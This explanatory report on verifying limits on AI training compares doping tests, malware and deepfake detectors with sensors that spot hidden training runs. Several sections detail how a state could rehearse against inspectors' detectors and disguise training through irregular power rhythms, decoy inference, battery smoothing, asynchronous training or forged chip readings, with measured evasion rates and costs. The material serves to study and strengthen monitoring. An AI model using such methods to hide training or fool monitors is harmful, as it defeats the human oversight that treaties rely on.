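Athletes have no button that returns "caught" or "clean", but they can know roughly where the limit is. Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, and athletes have injected a manufactured version to carry more oxygen to their muscles. Microdosing means using amounts small enough to keep the test results within the range that officials accept as natural. According to the review *Altitude and Erythropoietin*, athletes turned to it because tests for EPO had appeared. (In East Germany and later Russia, state laboratories did the rehearsing and screened athletes before they travelled.)

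In *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO doping*, Ashenden, Gough and colleagues (2011) tested whether small doses of EPO would evade the blood passport, which compares an athlete's blood values with that athlete's earlier ones. They gave small doses to ten volunteers, and the passport flagged none of them.

With a sample of only ten people, a passport that caught a quarter of such users would still miss all ten about one time in eighteen. So the result is compatible with a detection rate of 25%, though hardly with one of 50%. The review also notes that the researchers took no samples after the injections stopped. Tests in those weeks might have found signs of doping, because the body cuts its own production of new red cells once the drug is withdrawn.

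Athletes can stay under the limit and still gain an advantage. In the Ashenden study, the total amount of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, rose by up to 10%, and according to the review, a 5% rise is enough to improve performance at sea level. Testing may still have pushed athletes away from larger doses, which would benefit their health and their clean rivals.

The passport did much better in the 2019 trial *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, detecting 91.3% of the cyclists who received EPO. The two studies differ in several ways, so the gap between 91.3% and zero doesn't measure the effect of microdosing alone. The 2019 researchers warned that the rate might be lower in practice, because athletes may take smaller doses and testers don't know when they take them. In *Identification of Candidate Blood Biomarkers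 of Recombinant Human Erythropoietin Administration* (2025), Salamin, Ramic and colleagues still listed microdoses among the cases where the passport may fall short, and looked for new substances in the blood that could supplement it. A detection rate measured on people who aren't trying to stay under the limit probably overstates the rate for people who are.

### What a state could rehearse

A government that wanted to disguise a forbidden training run at a declared site wouldn't need a service like AVCheck to test its methods. It could take chips of the same type as the site's, attach power meters like those the inspectors use, and run both permitted and forbidden jobs. It could then build its own workload classifier from published research. It would know whether each job was permitted or forbidden, which inspectors often wouldn't. No foreign police force could seize the laboratory, and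 inspectors couldn't get the failed disguises from an archive like VirusTotal's.

Inspectors can also test their detectors in advance. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), Biggio, Corona and colleagues recommend that designers imagine the likely attacks, simulate them and fix the weaknesses before deployment. They expect this to slow evaders down but acknowledge that it can't cover attacks nobody has thought of.

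The state's copy would also be incomplete. It may lack the inspectors' exact thresholds, the position and calibration of their sensors, and whatever their intelligence agencies know. Suppose a disguise that passes the state's copy has a 60% chance of passing the real detector. With 300 independent variants and a 99% detection rate, as before, the chance of success is about 57% (0.95 × 0.6). Testing thousands more variants would raise this only to 60%, because errors in the copy would still leave the state with a 40% chance of exposure.

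The state could instead query the real detector by declaring unusual but lawful jobs and noting which ones made the inspectors ask questions. Each reaction would be an answer in Lowd and Meek's sense, but at ten jobs a day, 10,000 queries would take more than two and a half years. The state might need far fewer queries, because a power reading may have fewer adjustable features than an email. Still, a long series of odd jobs would look suspicious, and inspectors could make the answers less informative by also asking about ordinary jobs chosen at random.

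Evaders can hardly rehearse against some monitoring methods, including the three layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme that depend on people. A government can coach engineers for interviews, but it can't find out beforehand which of them will talk, and running the rehearsals means more people know the secret. Foreign intelligence agencies don't tell the government which of its disguises have failed.

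Random checks are hard to rehearse for a different reason. Suppose inspectors re-run 5% of the entries in a declared site's register, chosen at random, and the state has hidden its training run behind 60 false entries. The chance that they pick at least one false entry is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

The arithmetic is the same as with the 300 variants, but here it favours the inspectors, who can make the draws independent by choosing the entries themselves. The state may know every detail of the method and still not know which entries they will choose. When they choose a false entry, though, they will catch it only if re-running exposes it, and the state can test that beforehand.

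### Secret tests and tests that the parties trust

Li and colleagues conclude from the research on malware that evaders who rehearse on a substitute detector do much better when they know which features the real one examines. They therefore advise defenders to keep those features secret, for instance by choosing them at random. An antivirus firm can do this on its own, but treaty inspectors can't, because the governments they inspect have to agree to the test.

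An accused government would want to know how the test works. If the threshold is secret, outsiders can't check the false positive rate, and the government can claim that the inspectors picked it afterwards to suit the accusation. Before it lets sensors into its data centres, the government will also want to know what they record, since they might pick up commercial or military secrets. Publishing the details of a test also helps independent scientists find its weaknesses. Ashenden and colleagues knew which markers the blood passport used, so they could show that it missed microdosing. If the markers had been secret, dopers might still have discovered this by trial and error, but independent scientists would have had a much harder time.

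Randomness offers a partial way out. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, modelled a defender who must sort attackers from innocent users, and an attacker who chooses how to behave. The attacker's payoff is

U = R(v) − c·[1 if flagged, 0 if not]

where *R(v)* is the reward from attack *v* and *c* is the cost of detection. They found that the defender has to randomise. If the threshold is fixed, the attacker takes as much as possible while staying just below it. A defender who expects this lowers the threshold, the attacker adjusts, and neither ever has a reason to stop. The stable solution is to draw the threshold at random, with probabilities that roughly cancel the attacker's gain from being bolder. For example, if a larger hidden training run is worth 10 more units to a state, and detection costs it 100, then the larger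 run should carry a chance of detection about 10 percentage points higher. The state can know all these probabilities and still gain nothing by moving from the smaller run to the larger.

The model resembles the older "inspection game" between a customs inspector and a smuggler, but it fits an AI treaty imperfectly. It assumes the attacker keeps the reward even after detection. That is true if inspectors discover a training run only after the state has its AI system, but if they can stop the run halfway, the state loses much of the reward. The model also assumes that both players know how innocent users behave, but a government will know the ordinary work of its own data centres far better than any inspector does.

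A treaty body could disclose its sensors, statistical method, range of thresholds and measured false positive rate, and keep secret only the weekly draw of site, jobs and threshold. It could leave each draw, sealed, with a third party before the week began. If a government disputed an accusation, the third party would unseal the draw to show that the inspectors hadn't changed the rules after seeing the data. The government would learn the threshold only after that week was over.

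The drawback is that in some weeks a lenient draw would let through a violation that a stricter threshold would have caught. The envelope wouldn't work for intelligence. An agency that learns of a hidden project from an engineer will rarely expose the engineer to prove its case, so a government that doubts the accusation may see only a satellite photograph and a summary.

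## How detectors fare against methods they have not seen

Developers build detectors from past cases, and evaders look for methods those cases don't include. A detector's published score measures how well it catches new methods only if its developers tested it on some, and many developers don't run such tests.

Developers usually collect thousands of known cases, shuffle them, train the detector on most of them and test it on the rest. Malware comes in families of programs that share much of their code, so shuffling puts members of the same family in both the training and test data. If a collection holds 50 versions of one malicious app and the developer sets aside a random tenth for testing, the detector trains on about 45 versions and then only has to recognise about five near-copies. In use, it would also meet families that didn't exist when it was trained. A developer can imitate this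 by training on older cases and testing on newer ones, or by running a held-out test, which leaves every example of some evasion method out of the training data and then tests the detector on that method.

### Malware scores under a fairer test

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much the split matters for two well-known detectors of Android malware, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious, which is close to most estimates for Android apps in general. Their score, F1, combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malicious:

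F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

When apps were split at random into training and test sets, the detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83 respectively, where 1 is perfect. When both were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

The extended *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps spanning five years. DREBIN's score fell from 0.85 to 0.47. The score of DeepDrebin, a neural network using the same features, fell further, from 0.84 to 0.36, although the earlier work had suggested that deep learning might hold up better over time. The problem was milder for Windows programs and PDF files.

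These comparisons probably overstate the loss from new methods alone. The detectors trained on apps from the whole period in the random split but only on the first year's apps in the split by date, so part of the drop may come from having fewer examples. Antivirus firms also wouldn't leave a detector unchanged for two to four years.

The share of malware in the test can hide the loss completely. A detector that flags every app scores 0.95 if 90% of the apps are malicious and 0.18 if 10% are. MaMaDroid's developers had reported scores of up to 0.99 on a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious. When Pendlebury and colleagues put 90% malware in both the training and the test data, still split by date, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, about the same as flagging every app.

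### How long an unseen attack lasts

Testing a detector on malware newer than its training data can show how much new malware it misses, but not how long that malware goes unnoticed. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) measured how long zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before the public learns of it, go unnoticed. An antivirus program that compares files with known malware has no sample of such an attack to compare them with.

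Bilge and Dumitras worked at the security company Symantec. Some of its customers had agreed to let it record every program file they downloaded, harmless or not. After a flaw became public and Symantec had identified malicious files that exploited it, Bilge and Dumitras searched the old records of 11 million computers for the first appearance of those files. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average, with a median of eight months and a range from 19 days to 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

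The average is probably too low. Symantec's records began in February 2008, and attacks on two of the flaws appear in that month, so those attacks may have started earlier. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody ever discovered, because they have no disclosure date. The figures describe the antivirus programs of 2008 to 2011, so they are better treated as history than as an estimate for today.

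Wholly new kinds of malware are rare in more recent data. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) covers 3.2 million files first sent to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. In the last 12 weeks of that period, 75 malware families had at least ten files each after having none in the year before. They accounted for 2,709 of the 303,000 malicious files from those weeks, or less than 1%. The true share is somewhat higher, because the count leaves out rarer families and files without a family label.

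So an antivirus program can do well overall but struggle with new malware families, because most of the samples it scans are variants of known ones. AI tools that write malware might change this, as a later section discusses. But known families change too. *AndroTruth* (2025) reports that detectors were substantially worse at recognising later samples from familiar Android families than tests on randomly split data had suggested.

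Joyce and colleagues also gathered 6,315 malicious files that none of VirusTotal's roughly 70 antivirus products flagged at first. At least five unrelated products flagged each file a month or more later, by which time the firms could have studied the stored copies.

Some detectors are designed to flag unfamiliar cases. *FARM* (2026) describes one that sorts malware into families and sets aside files that fit none of them. It set aside 84% of files from families left out of its training, but only 20% of those from a family called vobfus. Vobfus often installs other malware, including two families the detector had been trained on, and the detector usually classified vobfus files as belonging to a family from its training. This error does little harm in an antivirus program, which would block the file anyway. It would matter much more if a treaty inspector's detector classified a forbidden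 computing job as a familiar permitted one.

### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, launched a public contest to build a deepfake detector. It filmed paid actors, made more than 100,000 clips with swapped faces, and gave entrants a large training set. It then ran their detectors on 10,000 clips they had never seen, half of them fake. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) gave the winner's accuracy as 65.18%, where guessing would get 50%. The winner had ranked fourth on the public test set, where another entry had the best accuracy, 82.56%, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how much any one detector's accuracy fell.

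*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) provides a better comparison. Half of the hidden clips came from the contest's own footage, with new actors but mostly familiar face-swapping methods, and the other half came from the internet. The winner's log loss, an error measure that penalizes confident mistakes heavily, was 0.20 on the contest's clips and 0.66 on the internet clips. A detector that answered "50% likely to be fake" every time would score about 0.69.

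The winning entries had still learned something that carried over to the internet clips. The best reached an AUC of 0.734, meaning that it gave a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random genuine clip about 73% of the time. (Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.) *DFGC 2021* (2021) reports that the top two entries did even worse when the organisers of a later contest retested them on that contest's fakes, which included new methods and deliberate attempts to fool detectors.

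Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on material that journalists, fact-checkers and social media users had flagged as suspicious during 2024. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. For each medium, they compared the AUC of three free detectors on this material with each detector's AUC on the data its developers had used. The first two columns of figures are averages across the three detectors.

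| Medium | AUC on developers' own test data | AUC on 2024 material | Best free detector after further training on 2024 material | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report average drops of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The audio and image figures match their detailed results, but the video results show an average drop of about 41%. By any of these figures, the free detectors performed close to chance.

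Unfamiliar methods explain part of the drop. Two of the video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, than on other clips. After further training on 2024 material, which included such clips, the gap shrank to 5.4%. The drop also had causes unrelated to novelty, such as background music, which cut the accuracy of the audio detectors even after further training.

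The collection is probably harder to classify than everyday material, because people often submitted clips they couldn't judge themselves. The commercial audio score is probably too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help decide which doubtful recordings were fake. The training and test material both dated from 2024, so the recovery after further training is little evidence of how well detectors would handle the following year's fakes.

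*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that its developers' own system, which was not trained on this collection, scored 0.822 on the videos and 0.915 on the images. This is an improvement on the free detectors of 2024. The same caution applies to these scores, because by 2026 the tools used to make the fakes were no longer new, and developers could train on other fakes made with them.

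Some newer contests are designed to test detectors on methods they have not seen. *ESDD 2026* (2025), the plan for a contest on detecting faked environmental sounds, sets aside one test for sounds from unfamiliar generators only. Two baseline detectors made notably more errors on that test than on sounds that came mostly from familiar generators.

### A steroid on no list

Laboratories test for steroids by breaking the substances in an athlete's urine into fragments, measuring the fragments' masses, and comparing the results with the patterns of known steroids. In 2002 the chemist Don Catlin and his colleagues used this method to find norbolethone, a steroid that no company had ever sold. They could identify it because researchers had tested the drug in the 1960s and recorded its pattern, as *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens* explains.

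The standard tests had no recorded pattern for tetrahydrogestrinone (THG), a modified hormone drug, so athletes who used it passed. In June 2003 a track coach anonymously sent a used syringe to the US Anti-Doping Agency. Catlin's laboratory identified the residue as THG and developed a test for it, and officials then found the drug in urine samples they had already collected.

The new test solved the problem only for THG. Chemists could alter testosterone or progesterone to make an almost limitless number of steroids that are not on any list. An androgen bioassay could detect such steroids because it measures whether a substance activates the androgen receptor, the protein through which testosterone acts on the body, rather than looking for a particular molecule. One version, which used yeast, confirmed that THG was a potent steroid, and scientists later detected THG in urine by combining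 a bioassay with mass measurements.

### Signatures and effects

The standard steroid test is a signature detector, because it looks for features of known examples. The bioassay is an effect detector, because it looks for something the activity must produce to work. A steroid that didn't activate the receptor would escape the bioassay, but it would also do little to build muscle. Ransomware likewise has to lock its victims' files, however its author disguises the code.

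A detector trained by machine learning can learn to detect either signatures or effects, and its developers may not know which. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the free deepfake detectors had learned quirks of their training data that real deepfakes don't share. If so, they were signature detectors, which would explain why so many of them fell to the level of guessing.

THG is the clearest case in which an effect detector held up better. The standard test missed the drug, while the bioassay responded to it. But this is one drug, and scientists used the bioassay only after they had learned of THG from the syringe. None of these studies tested both kinds of detector on the same set of unseen methods, so there is no measure of how much better effect detectors do.

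Detectors that look for effects also have weaknesses. The blood passport doesn't depend on which version of EPO an athlete used, but microdosing can keep the effect within the range it accepts. Effects can also have innocent causes, and an androgen bioassay responds to the testosterone that everybody produces naturally.

It's hard to name any effect that a deepfake must produce, since a perfect one would look exactly like a genuine recording. Chandra and colleagues' human analysts relied partly on information from outside the file, searching for the original footage and checking whether its source was trustworthy. These checks work whatever software made the fake. When the team leader rechecked a tenth of the items, the analysts disagreed on fewer than 10% of them. That figure may make the analysts look more reliable than they were, because they had excluded items they couldn't label.

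### Unseen methods in hidden AI training

Inspectors who used workload classification would train their detector on recordings of permitted and forbidden jobs. Unseen methods would include a training algorithm that moved data between chips in an unfamiliar rhythm, or a new chip whose power draw the inspectors had never recorded. New chips are a practical concern as China builds more of its own. Training in which most of the computing goes into running the model and learning from its answers could also be missed, because it could look much like ordinary use.

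The inspectors could test for this weakness by leaving one algorithm or type of chip out of the detector's training data, testing the detector on it, and repeating this for each one (the next section covers tests on disguised training). They should look at the worst result as well as the average, since a state would choose the method that the detector handles worst. An average like *FARM*'s 84% would offer little protection if the state could find a method that the detector handled as badly as *FARM* handled vobfus.

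The source of the examples matters too. Pendlebury and colleagues warn that if the harmless apps come from different years than the malicious ones, a detector may learn to tell the years apart. Inspectors could make the same mistake if they recorded all the forbidden jobs in their own laboratory and all the permitted ones at the state's data centres. The detector might then learn to recognise the laboratory, score almost perfectly in tests, and detect no forbidden jobs at the real sites.

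A large training run can't easily avoid occupying many chips for a long time, using a lot of electricity and giving off heat. Compute accounting relies on the chip use, so it doesn't need to recognise the algorithm, but it does need a correct figure for the smallest forbidden run. In the earlier example, a site took six months to accumulate enough unconfirmed chip-hours for such a run. If a new algorithm halved the chip-hours required, three months would be enough, and inspectors who didn't know about the algorithm would keep using the old limit.

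These effects also don't distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, since answering users' questions keeps a data centre's chips busy too. At a declared site, inspectors can compare the total with the register. An undeclared site has no register, but high electricity use would still be suspicious at a building the state says is a warehouse.

Inspectors could prepare for unseen methods by keeping their sensor readings. Symantec's old download records let Bilge and Dumitras date attacks that nobody had noticed at the time, and retests of stored urine identified athletes who had used THG. If an engineer later revealed a new way of disguising training, inspectors could search years of readings for it. But the search might come too late, because a training run can finish within weeks or months. After 312 days, the average length of the attacks Bilge and Dumitras found, a cheating state could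 already have its model.

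## Traces that hidden AI training leaves, and what it costs to mask them

Chips draw a lot of power both when they train a model and when they answer users' questions, so inspectors have to look for other differences between the two uses.

Answering a question takes a forward pass, in which the model turns the text it receives into a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each of the model's internal numbers, or weights, contributed to the error in that prediction. A weight update then changes the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass, so training on a page of text uses roughly three times as much energy as a forward pass alone.

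Large training runs also draw power in a steady rhythm, because thousands of chips compute nearly in lockstep, pause to exchange results and start again, often about once a second. A job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while exchanging results, according to *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026). Users send questions at random times, so a site that only answers them should have no such rhythm.

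Total energy use is a poor guide to whether chips are training a model, because inspectors don't know how much text the chips processed. A chip that reads three pages uses about as much energy as one that trains on a single page. Detectors therefore look mostly at how the readings change over time. An evader can make the pattern less regular or hide the weight update among other work, but can't leave out the backward pass or the update, because then the model would learn nothing. So disguising the training tends to slow it down or make the model learn less from each hour of computing. By comparison, repackaging a malware file takes almost no effort.

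### Readings from inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce about once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Some of the runs trained models, some used finished models, and others did unrelated work such as video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. Their detector was a random forest, a program that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees.

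They then played both evader and detector for five rounds. In each round they invented disguises aimed at the detector's weak points, tested them and retrained the detector on them. This produced 20 families of disguise, which made the chip look less busy, reduced its memory use, imitated other software, mixed training with inference (running a finished model), or spread the work over several chips. In the last round the evader could study the previous detector and practise against it.

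The contest went much like the one over image spam. New disguises usually worked at first, and in the fifth round some got past the previous detector up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the detector caught every disguise it had seen. Its overall accuracy was 98.2%, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute windows that contained no training.

The overall figure mostly measures how well the detector handles familiar disguises. Rahman and Tajdari also ran a held-out test, leaving out one family of disguises at a time. Average detection was 95.2% for families designed without inside knowledge of the detector. It fell to 92.2% when the average included the two families that exploited such knowledge, which were detected 87% and 43% of the time. Even without inside knowledge, one family that kept the chip less busy escaped detection about 40% of the time. The 43% is a better guide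 than the average to how well the detector would work against a state that had a copy of it.

The detector did best on disguised training that ran on several chips at once, which is the kind that matters most for a treaty. It caught at least 99.6% of it, because the traffic between the chips provided more evidence. But those tests used at most eight chips, and a forbidden run would need thousands. Rahman and Tajdari also built all their disguises with standard AI software, while a state could write its own low-level code for the chips.

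They also measured a desktop computer's power use at the wall socket for 49 workloads. Four families of disguise made the computer's main processor work hard, so the equipment outside the AI chip drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 during ordinary work. The chip's own readings did not show this increase. A second sensor would also help because the chip's readings pass through software the operator controls, so the operator could forge or replay them (a later section covers false proof).

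### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. Inspectors could own such a probe, so its readings wouldn't pass through the operator's software. The probe took about 10 million readings a second in five-second recordings. The 930 recordings of undisguised work covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A detector sorted them into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't trained on.

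Training was easiest to recognise by its weight update. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the speed of the chip's memory to limit this step, so the rest of the chip does less work and the chip briefly draws less current.

Another 680 recordings used four disguises, which broke up the update, slowed the chip, mixed real training with decoy inference, or mixed decoys with a lighter kind of training that changes only a small add-on to the model. In held-out tests, the detector caught at least 99% of the training under the first three disguises and between 48% and 88% of the lighter training. The lighter training's update filled only about 1% of each five-second recording, so it barely changed measurements taken over the whole recording.

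Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that searches the recording for the dip itself, and detection rose to at least 98%. The rule is an effect detector, but they wrote it after seeing how that disguise got through, so the 98% is little evidence of how well it would detect the next disguise. They also set the rule's threshold so that it raised no false alarms on their recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested the rule on the rest, it raised a few false alarms.

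The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% on the four models with reported figures. At those rates, a 90-day run would take between 125 and 293 days. The lighter training is also less useful for building a new model than for adapting an existing one, because it changes only a small add-on. The comparison may also have been too easy for the detector, since the recorded inference included reading prompts but not writing answers.

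Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the reverse approach, also on a single H200. He trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, so that it flagged whatever looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training that he hid within inference on a test day, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

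This detector relies on recordings of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains while inspectors are recording, the detector learns to accept training. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 clean ones used to set the threshold, and detection of one hidden run fell to zero. The detector still flagged almost all undisguised training, so inspectors who checked it with an ordinary training job would have thought it was working. Kimpson didn't test an evader who tuned a disguise against the detector.

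### A meter on the building's supply

A probe on every chip would be intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked how much a single meter on a facility's supply could detect. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one. For training, they used a model of data-centre power that Ko and Zhu (2025) built to study grid stability in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. They had to write their own model of inference and haven't checked it against real measurements.

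Their detector looks for the training rhythm, which drifts as chips heat up or slow down. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping slices and measures how strong each frequency is in each slice. It then looks for the best path through the slices, with one frequency *k* per slice:

score = (1/36) × the largest possible value of [Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|]

Here *L* is the strength of frequency *k* in slice *j* compared with a typical frequency in that slice, on a logarithmic scale. The second sum penalizes jumps between frequencies. A slowly drifting rhythm gets a high *L* in every slice and few penalties. Inference also produces strong frequencies, but they are scattered, so any path linking them has to jump. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

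With its threshold set to flag 1% of innocent five-minute windows, the detector caught at least 96% of windows containing undisguised training, using only two meter readings a second. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight classes of disguise in 46 settings. In 43 of them, the detector still caught at least 95% of windows. The most successful disguises varied the amount of work in each training step so much that the rhythm broke up. The strongest, a variant the researchers tested separately, hid 73% of windows.

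### The cost in learning

Varying the work doesn't slow the chips, but it wastes data. A bigger step uses more data, and each extra batch helps less than the one before. Kimpson and colleagues use a standard approximation:

progress per step = *B* / (*B* + *N*)

*B* is the number of small batches of data in the step, and *N* measures how noisy the data are. In the test, *N* was about 14. A step with 8 batches makes 36% (8/22) of the most progress one step could make, and a step with 64 batches makes 82% (64/78). The larger step uses eight times as much data to make 2.3 times as much progress.

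In tests that trained a small language model with 30 million weights, the strongest disguise needed 93% more computing to reach the same error, or 81% more after the settings were tuned for both the honest and the disguised run. Another version needed 267% more computing and hid only 55% of windows. No evader would choose it, so the relevant figure is 93%.

Masking may add less overhead for large models. If *N* is larger, big steps waste less data, and the formula's estimate for the disguise with the higher overhead falls from 163% at an *N* of 14 to 53% at 128. The formula underestimated the overhead measured for that disguise, so it is hard to guess whether its estimates would be too high or too low at larger scale. Nobody has measured the overhead on a model of the size a treaty would restrict.

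### Watching for a day

A large training run lasts weeks, so inspectors get many chances to catch it. Suppose that each five-minute window has an independent 27% chance of exposing the strongest disguise. An hour has 12 windows, so the chance that at least one exposes it is

1 − 0.73^12 ≈ 0.98

In the simulation the detector caught far fewer. One reason is that inspectors can't accuse a site on the basis of a single flag, because with 1% of innocent windows flagged, an innocent site would collect at least one flag on most days. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a test that adds up the evidence from successive windows and raises the alarm only when the total passes a limit. The limit keeps false alarms to about one innocent site in a thousand, however long the inspectors watch.

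| Time watched | Strongest disguise caught, if windows were independent and one flag were enough | Innocent sites flagged under that rule | Strongest disguise caught in simulation | Costlier disguise caught in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 11% | 44% | 68% |
| 6 hours | Over 99.9% | 52% | 75% | 100% |
| 24 hours | Over 99.9% | 94% | 87% | 100% |

The detector missed 13% of runs for a whole day because windows from the same run resemble one another. The stricter test can't explain the misses, because if windows were independent, a disguised run would produce about 78 flags in a day and an innocent site about 3, which almost any test could tell apart. The 27% is an average over runs that each kept their own basic rhythm all day, and some rhythms were much easier to detect than others. If half of all runs had a 53% chance of detection per window and the other half had 1%,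 the average would still be 27%, but the detector would never catch more than the first half, apart from false alarms.

The simulation was less extreme than that. In 15 of 200 runs with the strongest disguise, the detector flagged 2% of windows or fewer, hardly more than at an innocent site. For 25 of the runs that escaped, the evidence didn't grow over time on average, so watching for a month with the same test probably wouldn't have caught them either.

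The 87% could also be too high for a state that tests its methods in advance. Kimpson and colleagues gave their runs random rhythms, but a state with a copy of the detector could learn which rhythms escape detection and try to train at one of them. Its choice would be limited, because the rhythm depends on the size of the model, the chips and the network between them. How limited is an open question, and it may matter more than the 87% average.

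### Counting energy

Compute accounting requires measuring how much computing took place, which the rhythm doesn't show. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined whether total energy could show it. This is hard because the energy per operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's speed, all of which the operator controls. On Nvidia A100 chips, the declared work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). An operator who ran it at the low end could claim the high end and have 1.09 picojoules left over for each declared operation. Hidden operations used as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so that surplus could power about two of them.

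The hidden work also needs time on the chip. Given both limits, the energy reading can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format. This is a worst case that a real chip may not reach. In practice, Kimpson and colleagues built runs that hid work equal to 0.41 times that capacity, using a low-precision format poorly suited to large training runs.

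With all the further checks applied, the limit fell to 0.059. At the example site with 10,000 chips, that would be about 425,000 chip-hours a month, somewhat more than the 360,000 that the register left unconfirmed. But the figure comes from single chips, and some of the checks depend on knowing each chip's clock speed, which inspectors cannot yet verify from outside.

### Honest sites and other ways to train

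The rhythm detector picks up any regular rhythm, whether or not training causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five kinds of harmless load that repeat regularly, including inference requests that arrive on a fixed cycle. Three versions of an extended detector each classed at least 97% of these simulated loads as training. A government accused of hidden training could point to any of these loads as the source of the rhythm.

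Honest operators may also smooth out the power swings that training causes, because large swings can damage generators and other grid equipment. Jensen and colleagues designed a system called EasyRider that puts a battery in each rack of chips, so that the power drawn from the grid changes gradually, over tens of seconds. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes a cheaper method, which shifts the start times of jobs by a few seconds so that their swings partly cancel out. A state could use either method for good reasons and hide its training as a side effect. Inspectors could respond by metering the power between the battery and the chips, or by metering the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

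Some training has a slower rhythm than the detector is set to find. Kimpson and colleagues searched for rhythms that repeat every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. In a power recording that Jensen and colleagues used, the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart, and *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites rhythms measured at working sites, which repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. The search could include slower rhythms, but the detector would need longer slices of data.

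Asynchronous training, in which chips don't all wait for one another, may be even harder to detect. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) and related work, groups of chips take many steps on their own before they share results. The paper reports performance close to that of an established method of this kind. If the groups drift out of step, their power swings should partly cancel at the building's meter. Kimpson and colleagues simulated only one kind of asynchronous run, and their three detector versions caught it 47%, 59% and 100% of the time. A probe on each chip should still detect the weight updates, but none of the studies tested this.

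The people who built these detectors also invented all the disguises used to test them. They had good reason to look hard for weaknesses, and Rahman and Tajdari have asked others to try to beat theirs. But a state could employ more engineers for longer and would keep its best disguise secret. The studies also assume that nobody tampers with the sensors. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if governments stop trusting the readings, they may demand to see every job on every chip, or even require each other to switch the chips off, which would also end permitted uses.

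### Who can afford a disguise

Rahman and Tajdari argue that disguising the largest training runs is uneconomic. That would deter a company, much as a cryptocurrency miner has little reason to hide if hiding uses up the profit. A government that wants a model for military use may accept the cost, but it would still need more chips or more time.

In the earlier example, a declared site could gather the 2 million chip-hours for the smallest forbidden run in six months. If the disguise needs 93% more computing, the run would take 3.86 million chip-hours and eleven months. A state with plenty of spare chips could avoid the delay by using more sites, but inspectors might discover any of them. A state with few chips would have to wait, which would give inspectors five more months to find the run.

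## Long-term profiles of athletes and account holders

Inspectors who watch a site for months learn what is normal there, and a change from that can be evidence even when no single reading looks wrong. Anti-doping agencies and banks use the same idea. They used to check mainly whether a sample contained a banned drug or a payment looked like known fraud. Now they also check whether a person's record has changed in a way that has no innocent explanation.

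### One limit for everybody

In the 1990s laboratories had no test for manufactured EPO, so cycling's world federation, the UCI, limited haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. From 1997, men above 50% and women above 47% could not start a race. Schumacher (2016) reports in *Doping and anti-doping in cycling* that team doctors chose the limit by a show of hands.

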